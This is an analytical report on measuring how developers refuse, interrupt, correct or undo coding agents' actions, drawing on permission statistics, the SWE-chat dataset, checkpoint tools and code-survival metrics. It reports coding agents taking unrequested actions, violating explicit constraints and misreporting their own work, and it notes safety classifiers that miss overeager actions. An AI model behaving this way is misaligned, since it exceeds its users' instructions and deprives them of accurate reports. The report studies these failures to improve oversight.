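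Schulz doesn't give the average, and his summary doesn't make clear whether the rate is the share of proposed edits that developers accepted or the number of edits accepted per developer. That number would rise if experienced developers simply used the agent more. The finding is therefore useful for comparing groups of developers, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%.

Cursor had expected less experienced developers to accept more. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may direct the agent better, feel more confident judging its code, or give it smaller and better-defined tasks. According to LeadDev, a trade publication that covered the study, experienced developers were also more likely to start by asking for an explanation or a plan. If they accept more because their requests are better, the higher rate means that the agent did more of what they wanted, but if they are just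 more confident, the edits they accept may be no better. A general willingness to accept suggestions wouldn't explain the difference, because junior developers accepted more from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature.

A developer who doesn't accept a proposed edit hasn't necessarily refused it. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes an agent at Google that suggests code fixes. Sometimes the suggested fix was correct, but the developer typed it in by hand instead of applying it. According to the study, these developers may not have realized they could apply the fix directly, or may have been using an editor in which the link for applying it didn't work. A count of applied fixes would treat these cases as failures, even though the developers ended up with the same code.

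### How settings remove decisions

Anthropic's 3% covers only the actions that produced a prompt, and many users have changed their settings to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal program had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are practically equivalent, such as permission to run anything in Python. Those two shares add up to 48%, close to the 49.5%, so they are probably shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that allows nearly any command.

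A developer might add such a rule so that the agent can run a test script, but the rule would also let the agent run, without a prompt, Python scripts that delete files or change settings.

Other users turn off the prompts more directly. Anthropic reports that 62% had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Those sessions contain almost no decisions to count, even if the agent takes many unrequested actions. They also aren't a random sample of sessions, because full auto-approval becomes more common as people gain experience with the tool, according to Anthropic research summarized by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

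Looser settings can raise or lower the rejection rate per prompt, as the earlier example of 200 tool calls showed. Turning off prompts for edits may remove the ones users were most likely to reject, since a preview of changed lines is easier to judge than a command. Anthropic's figure shows only that users refused less than 3% of everything the agent proposed.

### Rejection rates after auto mode

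Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview on its Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had pinned another default kept it, and some others were asked once whether to switch. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change their default later. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week, on the same three plans.

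The published share of prompts that users accept had already risen before these changes in the default, from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account of how it built auto mode to 97% by August. Better models may have proposed fewer objectionable actions, or people may have grown more used to approving. The mix of users still counted may also have changed, and the earlier 7% of prompts not accepted may have included dismissed ones. Anthropic doesn't say enough about either figure to distinguish these explanations, so the two numbers don't establish a trend.

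The break in August is larger. Suppose a tool has 1,000 users who each see 100 prompts a week. 900 of them refuse 1% of their prompts, and 100 more careful users refuse 10%. Together they refuse 1,900 of 100,000 prompts, or 1.9%. Then the default changes. Most of the first group accept the new default, while most of the careful users go back to manual approval, so 100 of the first group and 80 of the careful users still see prompts. They refuse 900 of 18,000 prompts, or 5%. The rejection rate has more than doubled and the number of refusals has fallen by more than half, although users are just as careful as before and the agent proposes the same actions.

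Sessions in auto mode can still produce some approval prompts, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. These prompts aren't comparable with the routine ones of early 2026, because the agent in those sessions has kept attempting actions the classifier flagged as risky. Non-interactive runs can also produce denials without anyone refusing an action. From version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual mode if nobody has set a mode, and Anthropic says that calls needing approval are then denied unless a rule, a script or the calling program approves them.

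The classifier's own blocks can't simply be used to continue the old series. At Gusto, one of the companies in Anthropic's announcement, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a classifier block. This may be evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", as Anthropic says, but false alarms could produce a similar figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 25 harmless calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one block. Whether Gusto's sessions typically contain about that many harmless calls is unknown, and the classifier has changed since Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate.

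A classifier block also means something different from a user's refusal. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat any action the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, which is close to testing whether anyone requested the action. But its block rules are mainly about serious harm, and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. An unrequested refactoring there that a developer in Manual mode would have refused now goes through without a decision by the developer or the classifier.

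A usable series would therefore have to follow the same users in the same mode, report how many calls ran without a prompt, and start again on 14 August. Such a series becomes harder to produce as fewer people see prompts. Willison (2026) asked Anthropic staff how the company runs the agent safely, and they told him that almost everyone there uses auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic had earlier built a test set of 52 real overeager actions, partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The classifier missed 17% of these actions. If employees now see few prompts, their refusals will supply few new examples for testing whether the miss rate has improved.

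## How often do people interrupt or correct an agent, and why?

When no permission prompt appears, a user who objects to the agent's actions has to stop it or write to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. In the public SWE-chat sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in a message on another 45.7%.

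### Experience and auto-approval

Anthropic compared the interactive sessions of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions each person had completed. The 5% rate is for people with around 10 sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in over 40%.

Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action before it runs and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. New users therefore rarely need to interrupt it. If so, some of the extra interruptions by experienced users replace refusals. A developer who dislikes a command can select "No" in Manual mode before it runs, but has to press Esc if it is already running.

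The two trends are separate averages, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. If experienced users ran 40% of their turns under full auto-approval, they would interrupt 9% of turns overall if their rate was 9% in both manual and auto-approved sessions. The overall rate would also be 9% if they interrupted 12% of manually approved turns and 4.5% of auto-approved ones, and auto-approval would then go with less intervention. Comparing the two kinds of session among equally experienced users would distinguish these cases.

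Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. People with 750 sessions are unusual, since reaching that number between late September and the study's publication in mid-February required about five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent and left early count only towards the rates for new users.

The 5% starting point may also be out of date, because it predates auto mode becoming the default. A beginner who would once have refused a prompt may now have to interrupt the agent to object.

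These rates are per turn, while the 3% refusal rate is per permission prompt, so they can't be compared. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found about four turns in a typical session and around 10 agent actions per user prompt. With that many actions per prompt, users who interrupt 9% of turns stop the agent less than once per 100 actions. If interruptions were independent, 31% of four-turn sessions would contain at least one interruption at the 9% rate, and 19% would at the 5% rate.

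### Why people stop the agent

Anthropic had Claude analyze a sample of 500,000 interruptions, along with the surrounding session, and group the reasons. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging, or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to proceed independently | 7% |
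| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% |

The listed shares add up to 68%, so about a third of interruptions happened for other reasons. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying sessions because of privacy constraints, so the categories depend on Claude's judgment.

The category closest to unrequested action, "Claude was slow, hanging, or excessive", combines three different complaints. It covers both someone who gives up on a frozen test run and someone who sees the agent rewriting a second module. "Excessive" might also refer to too many file searches or too long an answer. If the category's 17% share were the same at every level of experience, it would account for about 0.9% of new users' turns and 1.5% of experienced users' turns.

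Interruptions over unrequested actions could be more common than that, because some of them are probably counted as corrections. Baumann and colleagues describe a SWE-chat user who asked the agent to update a README, a project's introductory document. The agent started running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A classifier could reasonably label that a correction or excessive work.

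Other interruptions involve no complaint. A developer may stop the agent because it has already found the bug, or because they would rather run the tests themselves. Those two reasons account for 14% of interruptions in Anthropic's sample. In another 5%, the user changed the requirements, which doesn't necessarily mean the agent had done anything wrong.

Many interruptions also come just before the agent starts work on a plan. Claude Code leaves plan mode through a special tool call, which makes up 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat but is the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent at this point, before it has changed any code. Some of these interruptions are probably rejected plans, so one study could count the same decision as a refusal and another could count it as an interruption.

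### How SWE-chat measures pushback

SWE-chat relies on Entire, an open-source tool that, once a developer turns it on, saves transcripts of coding sessions to a separate branch of the project's repository. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with these transcripts and download them. Their September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 user prompts. It covers eight widely used coding agents, but about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

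Interruptions leave a notice in the transcript. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, labels every other user message based on the conversation up to that point. The four labels are correction (the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent), rejection (the user refuses or reverts the work without offering an alternative), failure report (the user says the agent's work is broken) and not pushback (anything else). Because interruptions don't go through this step, the two Claude Code rates can be added, so 50.2% of turns contain either an interruption or pushback.

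Pushback in half of all turns doesn't mean that the agent failed that often, because the definition of a correction includes requests such as "on second thought, skip the tests", where the user may have changed their mind. The labelling model was also instructed to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases that contain words such as "wrong" or "broken". Pushback was most common, at 74%, in two groups of prompts, one of them about user interfaces. People working on an interface often have to see a version before they know what they want changed. Another model rated 87.5% of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so much of the pushback seems to be routine direction in sessions that ended reasonably well.

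The labels also contain many errors. Two human annotators agreed on whether a message was pushback in 85 of 90 cases. The Qwen model matched the agreed human labels 79% of the time on that question and 67% of the time when it had to choose among all four labels. GPT-5.4 matched them 83% and 74% of the time, but Baumann and colleagues chose the cheaper model because each label requires reading the session so far.

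If the Qwen model is wrong equally often about pushback and ordinary messages, the true pushback rate is about 43%, close to the published 45.7%. If nearly all its errors go in one direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 67%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking these labels at face value, but labeling errors don't affect the interruption rate.

Figures from SWE-chat's first release, in April 2026, can differ considerably from later ones. That version had 6,000 sessions and more than 355,000 tool calls, according to Tang and colleagues. By September, the number of sessions had more than tripled, the number of repositories had grown from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85% to 68.8%. The share of agent-written code that reached users' commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, but the mix of projects and agents changed so much that this rise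 doesn't by itself show that agents improved. Baumann and colleagues found that interruption and pushback rates in Claude Code sessions stayed fairly stable from January to September.

Some of the worst sessions are missing from both releases. If a user abandons everything the agent did, the transcript is never committed, so SWE-chat doesn't include it. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions they had and found that one of the most common problems was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. The true interruption rate among these developers is therefore probably somewhat higher than 4.5%.

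### How often the agent stops to ask

The two studies found broadly similar interruption rates but differ on how often Claude Code stops to ask the user something. Anthropic found that it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the committed code the agent wrote, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues call it surprising that the agent stopped in so few turns.

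The most likely cause is a difference in what counts as a stop. Baumann and colleagues' example of a stop uses the `AskUserQuestion` tool, which shows the user a set of options. Their data contain 8,601 calls to this tool, or about 3.8 per 100 user prompts across all agents. This is close to the reported rate, which suggests that they counted tool calls. If so, an agent that ends its turn by writing "Should I update the tests too?" would not count as having asked.

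Anthropic seems to have used a broader definition. Claude drew up Anthropic's list of reasons for Claude stopping from a sample of completed turns. The reasons include offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and requesting missing credentials or access (12%). An agent can do all of these in ordinary text.

The mix of tasks may also affect these rates. In SWE-chat, agents asked a question in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, restructured or connected, but in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test. A sample with more code-writing would therefore show more questions. But users also interrupt more often during code-writing, so the task mix alone wouldn't easily change which of the two rates is higher.

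The populations also differ. SWE-chat's users are early adopters who publish their work, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository. These users most often give precise technical instructions, which could leave the agent with less to ask about. But they push back on nearly half of turns, so their instructions evidently leave much unspecified. Changes in the models are a weaker explanation, because how often the agent asked questions was also fairly stable from January, when Anthropic was still collecting data.

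SWE-chat is public, so researchers could test whether differing definitions explain the disagreement by counting turns that end with a written question. If including them raised the rate well above 5%, most of the disagreement would disappear.

### One message, several labels

Classifying users' messages is also difficult. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from recorded sessions to see how other agents would have handled the same work. For part of this project, a model labeled users' messages as corrections, rejections, interruptions, redirections or none of these.

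In one session, a user asked for a small change to a command-line tool. When the agent began editing the code, the user rejected the edit and told it to create a branch first. The user's message fits the label "rejected", which includes refusing a tool call. It also fits "redirected", because the user changed the approach in response to what the agent was doing. If the user thought a new branch was an obvious first step, "corrected" would fit too. Claude Code's event log would show a refused edit, although the user wanted the edit and objected only to where the agent was making it.

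The table applies the definitions from SWE-chat and SWE-WhatIf to the same messages. The first three messages are examples from the instructions Baumann and colleagues gave their model.

| User's message | SWE-chat | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you use a list here?" | Not pushback | Corrected, if the user doubts the choice |
| "Same error, try again" | Failure report | Corrected |
| "On second thought, skip the tests" | Correction | Redirected if the agent's work prompted it, otherwise none |
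| Context the agent needed but could not have known | Correction | None |
| Refusal of an edit, with a request to create a branch first | Interruption or correction, depending on the transcript | Rejected, redirected or corrected |

Elsewhere in their study, Kim and colleagues use a second set of labels that includes "objected", "questioned", "reverted" and "repeated" but has no label for interruptions. The number of rejections counted in the same sessions can therefore change substantially with the choice of labels. Comparisons between studies are safer for pushback as a whole than for its subtypes, but even the totals will differ if one study counts skeptical questions and the other doesn't.

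Despite the inconsistent labels, users do seem to push back on behavior that makes sessions go worse. Kim and colleagues replayed 89 recorded sessions, telling one agent to repeat the actions users had pushed back on and another to avoid them. They scored each replay on the goals the agent met and how few messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions had a win rate of 66.3%, counting ties as half a win. This evidence is weaker than the win rate suggests, because the simulated users came from the same recordings as the list of actions to avoid. An agent told in advance what a particular user disliked should need fewer corrections from a copy of that user.

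### What a low interruption rate can mean

A low interruption rate is good if the agent is doing what the user wants. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, according to Anthropic. This makes it less likely that interventions fell just because people stopped paying attention. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees probably know the tool better than most users do.

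A session in which the user never interrupts or objects is much harder to interpret without a separate measure of success. The simulated users in SWE-WhatIf read every tool call and accept every result that the real user didn't object to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real user may be dissatisfied without saying so, or may only skim the agent's work. They also tell the model that lists an agent's costly actions to include unrequested work only if the user reverted it, objected to it or questioned it. The list therefore omits unrequested changes that nobody noticed, and interruption and pushback rates omit them for the same reason.

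Some users give up without complaining. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic classed a session that ran into trouble as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If a novice closes the window without pressing Esc or writing a correction, the record contains no interruptions or pushback, even though the agent failed. This could partly explain why new users have a lower interruption rate.

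Often the user isn't watching. Most turns are too short to leave much time to interrupt, with a median of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes at the peak in Anthropic's data and at least 55 minutes in SWE-chat, and few people will watch a terminal for that long.

Breaking down the interruption rate by turn length would help show whether people were watching. Suppose a user who is watching interrupts 5% of 45-second turns, and reasons to interrupt arise at a constant rate. The chance of an interruption during a ten-minute turn would then be

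$$1 - 0.95^{600/45} \approx 0.50$$

If the user interrupted only 5% of ten-minute turns, either the agent made far fewer mistakes per minute on long tasks than on short ones, or the user was doing something else. The second is usually more plausible, because people hand over long tasks largely so they can do something else.

Users who were away while the agent worked can still object afterwards. In SWE-chat, the pushback rate was roughly 46% even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that users who rely fully on the agent are not entirely passive. Few interruptions followed by frequent corrections suggest that people check the result instead of watching the work. That can be sensible for reversible edits, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible damage such as a deleted database.

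If both rates are low, the records can't distinguish good work from work that nobody checked. A more reliable method is to have someone compare the agent's actions with the request in a random sample of turns without objections. Only this kind of check would find the deleted cache in the date-parser session.

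## What do undone edits and restored checkpoints show?

A user who reviews an agent's work only after the turn has ended can still discard it by restoring a checkpoint, deleting lines by hand or leaving files out of the commit. In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code the agents wrote reached a commit. The agent or the user overwrote or deleted the other 40.6%. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code was unrequested, because people also discard code they asked for and sometimes keep code they didn't.

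### When the tools save a state

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt, before the agent changes anything. According to Anthropic, the tool keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Microsoft says VS Code also saves the affected project files before it processes each request.

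Cursor's checkpoints cover only the agent's changes. Cursor stores these checkpoints on the user's machine, apart from the project's Git history, and cleans them up automatically. According to a reply in the company's support forum thread *Cursor 3*, version 3 of the editor creates a checkpoint at every prompt where the agent changes code.

Cline, an agent that runs in a code editor's sidebar, saves its state much more often. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a snapshot after every tool call, including shell commands. Each snapshot is a commit in a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the project's own. If the agent edits three files one after another, the user gets three checkpoints and can restore the files, the conversation or both from any of them.

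Gemini CLI saves a checkpoint just before an editing tool runs, if the user has turned the feature on. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it saves the project's files in a shadow Git repository in the user's home directory, and the conversation and pending tool call in a separate file. The `/restore` command brings back all three. The user then sees the proposed tool call again and can run, change or ignore it.

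How often a tool saves affects what its users can undo. Suppose an agent fixes a date parser and, in the same turn, adds an unrequested configuration file. A Claude Code user who restores the previous checkpoint loses both the fix and the file, so it makes more sense to delete the file by hand. A Cline user can return to the state between the two edits, and a VS Code user can reverse just the second edit with the Undo button. Restore records from Claude Code will therefore tend to omit small unwanted additions to otherwise good work, and a restore may also discard changes the user liked.

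### What a restore leaves in place

Claude Code's checkpoints track changes made with its file-editing tools, which Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo file changes the agent made with a shell command such as `sed -i`.

Edits by subagents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task, usually stay in place too. Claude Code also skips symbolic and hard links, which give a file a second name or location, and warns the user how many files it skipped. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a Cursor user reported that restoring a checkpoint in a pre-release version from March 2026 undid only the main agent's changes.

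Tools that save the whole project miss fewer changes, but they can undo the user's own work. GitHub warns that rewinding in Copilot's terminal program reverts every change made in the workspace since the snapshot, including manual edits and the results of shell commands. It also deletes any files created since then. Gemini CLI has both kinds of undo. Its `/restore` command reverts all the project's files, while `/rewind`, according to Google, undoes only what the agent's editing tools changed.

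The table summarizes the makers' documentation for each feature. The entries for Cline and `/restore` follow from each snapshot covering all the project's files.

| Restore feature | Files changed by shell commands | User's own later edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Not restored | Usually left alone |
| VS Code | Effects of commands not reversed | Not mentioned |
| Cursor | Not mentioned | Left alone |
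| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Not restored | Left alone |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Restored | Also reverted |
| Cline | Restored | Also reverted |
| Copilot in the terminal | Restored | Also reverted |

Even a snapshot of the whole project can be taken too late to capture its original state. Gemini CLI takes one before an editing tool runs. If the agent first runs a shell command that rewrites ten files and then makes an edit, the first snapshot already contains the rewritten files.

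Snapshots of project files can't reverse effects outside the project either, so none of these tools' documented restore features would bring back the build cache the agent deleted in the date-parser session.

Sometimes a restore doesn't bring back the files it should. In *Revert changes not actually reverting*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a reply confirmed a bug in which the revert button failed to restore files for some users of a version from May 2026. In Claude Code, a restore can fail if the program has already deleted the snapshots. A log entry for a restore would therefore be evidence that the user wanted to go back, but not that the files changed.

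### How often people restore a checkpoint

The checkpoint documentation for these tools doesn't include data on how often people use the feature. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, which documents a competing agent called Hermes Agent, comes closest. It says that "most users never use /rollback" but gives no figure. The company cites this and the storage that snapshots take up as reasons for turning them off by default. Even if the remark is accurate, those users may still often undo the agent's work by using Git or asking the agent to reverse its changes.

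A rate for one tool might not apply to another. Cline presents checkpoints as a substitute for reviewing each change in advance. It suggests turning on auto-approval, letting the agent finish, reviewing the result and going back to the last good checkpoint if something is wrong. People who follow that advice will restore checkpoints more often than people who read each edit first, even if both groups dislike the same edits. Some of their restores will undo edits that a more cautious user would have refused at a permission prompt.

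A restore rate that measures undone edits should exclude restores of the conversation alone, because they leave the code unchanged. The denominator should include only turns with edits.

Suppose an agent changes files in 60 of 100 turns, and the user restores files three times. Two restores each undo one turn of edits, and the third undoes four. Three restores for 60 turns with edits is a rate of 5%, but the restores undid the edits of six turns, or 10%. Neither figure shows how many of those six turns the user objected to. For the third restore, the problem might have started in the first of the four turns, with the other three building on it, or it might have been in the last turn alone if the user chose an earlier checkpoint than necessary.

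### How to measure code survival

Code survival measures compare what the agent wrote with what remains later, so they don't depend on how the user discarded the rest. They cover manual deletions and files left out of a commit, which leave no restore event. Copilot's telemetry in VS Code includes a survival metric, and SWE-chat has two.

One approach is to check how much of an edit remains in the file at set times afterward. Suppose an agent adds a 40-line function. Ten minutes later, the user has deleted ten of the lines and renamed a variable that appears in eight others. If only identical lines count, 22 of the 40 have survived, or 55%. If lines with small changes also count, the figure is 75%. If the user deletes the whole function that evening, both figures will have been far too high as estimates of what the user kept. But timed checks also cover work that is never committed, which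 commit-based measures can miss.

Baumann and colleagues measure survival at the commit. For each changed file, they start with the version from before the agent's work and replay the agent's edits in order. They label every line as either already present or written by the agent. They then compare the result with the committed file and calculate two rates:

$$\text{coding efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}}$$

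$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{agent lines left after its own rewrites}}$$

Suppose the agent writes a 100-line function, the user objects to part of it, and the agent replaces 30 lines. It has now written 130 lines, of which 100 are left. The user deletes 20 of these, rewrites five and commits the remaining 75. Coding efficiency is 75/130, or 58%, and the survival rate is 75/100, or 75%.

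According to Baumann and colleagues, agents typically overwrite their own code because the user has pushed back and told them to redo it. The survival rate misses these objections because it leaves out the overwritten lines, which the user rejected just as clearly as the lines they deleted themselves. The 59.4% figure is coding efficiency, which counts the overwritten lines as waste.

### What happened to the rest of the code

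Baumann and colleagues divide sessions into three coding modes by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. In the first release, from April 2026, 22.7% of sessions were human-only coding (the agent wrote none of the committed code), 36.5% were collaborative, and 40.8% were vibe coding (the agent wrote more than 99%). Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

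The table shows what happened to the agents' code in the first release, excluding human-only sessions. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows, and it should be the code that users overwrote themselves.

| What happened to the agent's code | Both modes | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the commit | 44.3% | 38.2% | 59.0% |
| Agent overwrote it | 9.3% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
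| User deleted it | 42.2% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| User overwrote it | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

The overall efficiency has since risen to 59.4%, so at least some of the other shares must have fallen. In the April data, users deleted about three-quarters of the code that didn't reach a commit. Users rarely rewrote the agent's lines themselves.

But "user deleted it" covers any line that the agent's recorded edits left in place and that is missing from the commit. If an agent writes a temporary script with its editing tool and removes it with a shell command, a replay of the edits alone would still contain the script, and the deletion would probably count as the user's. Some of the 42.2% may therefore be lines the agent deleted itself. A restored checkpoint would probably count as a user deletion too.

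Moved or rewritten code could also inflate the category, for example when a user deletes a function from one file and writes a similar one in another. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. In four it reappeared with few changes, and in the other four the committed code was somewhat similar. Even if all the discarded code in the September release had been deletions, adding back 8% of it would raise coding efficiency by only about three percentage points. The audit supports the claim that people discard this code, but it doesn't show why.

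The sessions missing from the analysis are a bigger problem. Baumann and colleagues included only the 47.7% of sessions that they could match clearly to committed lines. The entirely abandoned sessions that never reach SWE-chat would have had an efficiency of zero.

Leaving out human-only sessions may have a similar effect. Baumann and colleagues describe the agent in these sessions as helping with code comprehension, debugging or Git, and in many of them it probably wrote no code. But the mode depends only on what was in the commit, so a session also counts as human-only if the user discarded all the code the agent wrote and replaced it with their own. In the first release, human-only sessions had slightly lower success ratings than the others, as one would expect if some of them were failures of this kind. Counting the agent's edits in these sessions would show how common such failures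 are.

### Why vibe coders keep more

In the first release, users kept 59.0% of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions and 38.2% in collaborative ones. Baumann and colleagues say that in the vibe coding sessions, the agent's output may have been better targeted or users may have scrutinized it less.

Some of the gap also follows from the definitions. If a user replaces 50 of an agent's 1,000 lines with their own, the agent has written 95% of the commit, and the session counts as collaborative. So a session can't count as vibe coding if the user rewrites more than a little of the agent's code. This effect is probably small, since users overwrote less than 5% of the agent's code in either mode. Deletions account for most of the gap, and deleting code doesn't by itself move a session out of vibe coding.

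The security results give some support to the explanation that vibe coders check less. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of weakness, on the project before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones. If vibe coders kept more code because it was better, we would expect it to have fewer weaknesses.

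This is indirect evidence, since many users wouldn't recognize these weaknesses even if they read every line. A third of the findings came from a single rule about version tags in the files that configure GitHub's automated jobs. If vibe coders have agents write more of those files, their rate of findings will be higher no matter how carefully they read the code. Still, a high survival rate in a session where the user wrote almost nothing is poor evidence that the user approved of each change.

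### From discarded to unwanted

Users sometimes plan to discard some of the code an agent writes. Anthropic and Cline both recommend checkpoints for trying several solutions. If a user asks for three equally long versions of a function and keeps the best one, coding efficiency is 33%, even though the agent did what the user asked.

Temporary debugging code is another example. To find out why a date parser crashes, an agent may add 15 lines that print intermediate values, then remove them once it has found the bug. The user never mentioned those lines and wouldn't want them in the commit, but adding them was reasonable. They lower coding efficiency even though no one objected to them.

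Users also change their minds. In one SWE-chat session, the user first wanted to hide a command in a command-line tool and later decided to remove it entirely. Any code the agent wrote to hide the command was what the user had asked for, but it was useless by the end. In the first release, a model that labeled user behavior classified the user as mainly changing direction in 5% of vibe coding sessions and 10% of the others. Smaller changes of mind within a session are probably more common.

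Some discarded edits are plain errors. In another session, the agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation parameter despite the user's corrections. Strictly speaking, nobody had asked for that change, but the agent was trying and failing to do what the user wanted. That is a different problem from adding a feature on its own initiative, although a survival measure counts both as discarded lines.

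Unrequested code can also survive, whether or not the user noticed it. Survival in SWE-chat means only that the code reached a commit. In one of the dataset's examples of a rejection, the code counted as a success when the agent committed it, but the user then reverted it and asked for a completely different approach.

A simple formula shows why the overall rate can't settle how much of the discarded code was unrequested. Let $u$ be the share of the agent's lines that nobody requested, and let $d_u$ and $d_r$ be the shares of unrequested and requested lines that don't reach a commit. The overall share of discarded lines is then

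$$D = u\,d_u + (1-u)\,d_r$$

In the September release, $D$ is 0.406. If 10% of the agent's lines are unrequested and 60% of these are discarded, then about 38% of requested lines are discarded, and unrequested code makes up 15% of all discarded lines. If instead 30% of the agent's lines are unrequested and 80% of these are discarded, then about 24% of requested lines are discarded, and unrequested code makes up 59% of all discarded lines.

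Both sets of numbers are invented, and they fit SWE-chat's result equally well. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to compare a sample of the discarded lines with what the user had asked for.

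## How many of these events concern actions nobody requested?

Tang and colleagues compared what coding agents did with what users asked for in 20,574 sessions. They identified 16,118 breakdowns that users objected to in writing. In 10.20% of these, the agent went beyond the request on its own initiative, and in 38.33% it violated something the user had stated outright.

### How the study found breakdowns

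The sessions came from two public sources. SpecStory is a tool that exports coding-agent conversations as text files, which some developers commit to public repositories. Tang and colleagues searched GitHub for these files in April 2026 and found 14,789 sessions, the oldest from September 2024. The other 5,785 sessions came from an early version of SWE-chat, a dataset by Baumann and colleagues. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor and about 8,300 in a terminal. Claude Code accounts for most of the terminal sessions. For roughly 70% of the editor sessions, the export doesn't identify the agent.

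The study calls each breakdown a misalignment episode. An episode counts only if the user sends a message correcting the agent or objecting to what it did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 processed the sessions in three passes.

In the first pass, the model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn eight may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn three. It wrote 29,896 records, one for each breakdown, with quotations as evidence. To fit long sessions into the model's input, the researchers shortened the agent's turns, in some cases to 500 characters, but kept the user's messages in full.

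Many of those records were false alarms. When the researchers read 100 of them, they found that the model had sometimes flagged behavior the user hadn't minded. It had also recorded steps as skipped because they weren't in the log. In the second pass, the model therefore checked whether the quotations supported each record, and it kept 16,118, or 54%. Two people then read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine. They also rated how completely the first two passes had covered 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

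In the third pass, the model labeled each episode's form, cause, damage and resolution. To check the labels, two researchers labeled 100 episodes themselves. The model matched their agreed labels 84% of the time on the form of the breakdown but only 64% on the severity of the damage. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole process on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and labeled their form similarly.

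### Overreach and violated constraints

The table shows how often each form of breakdown appeared. An episode can have more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the user's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
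| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreached on its own initiative | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

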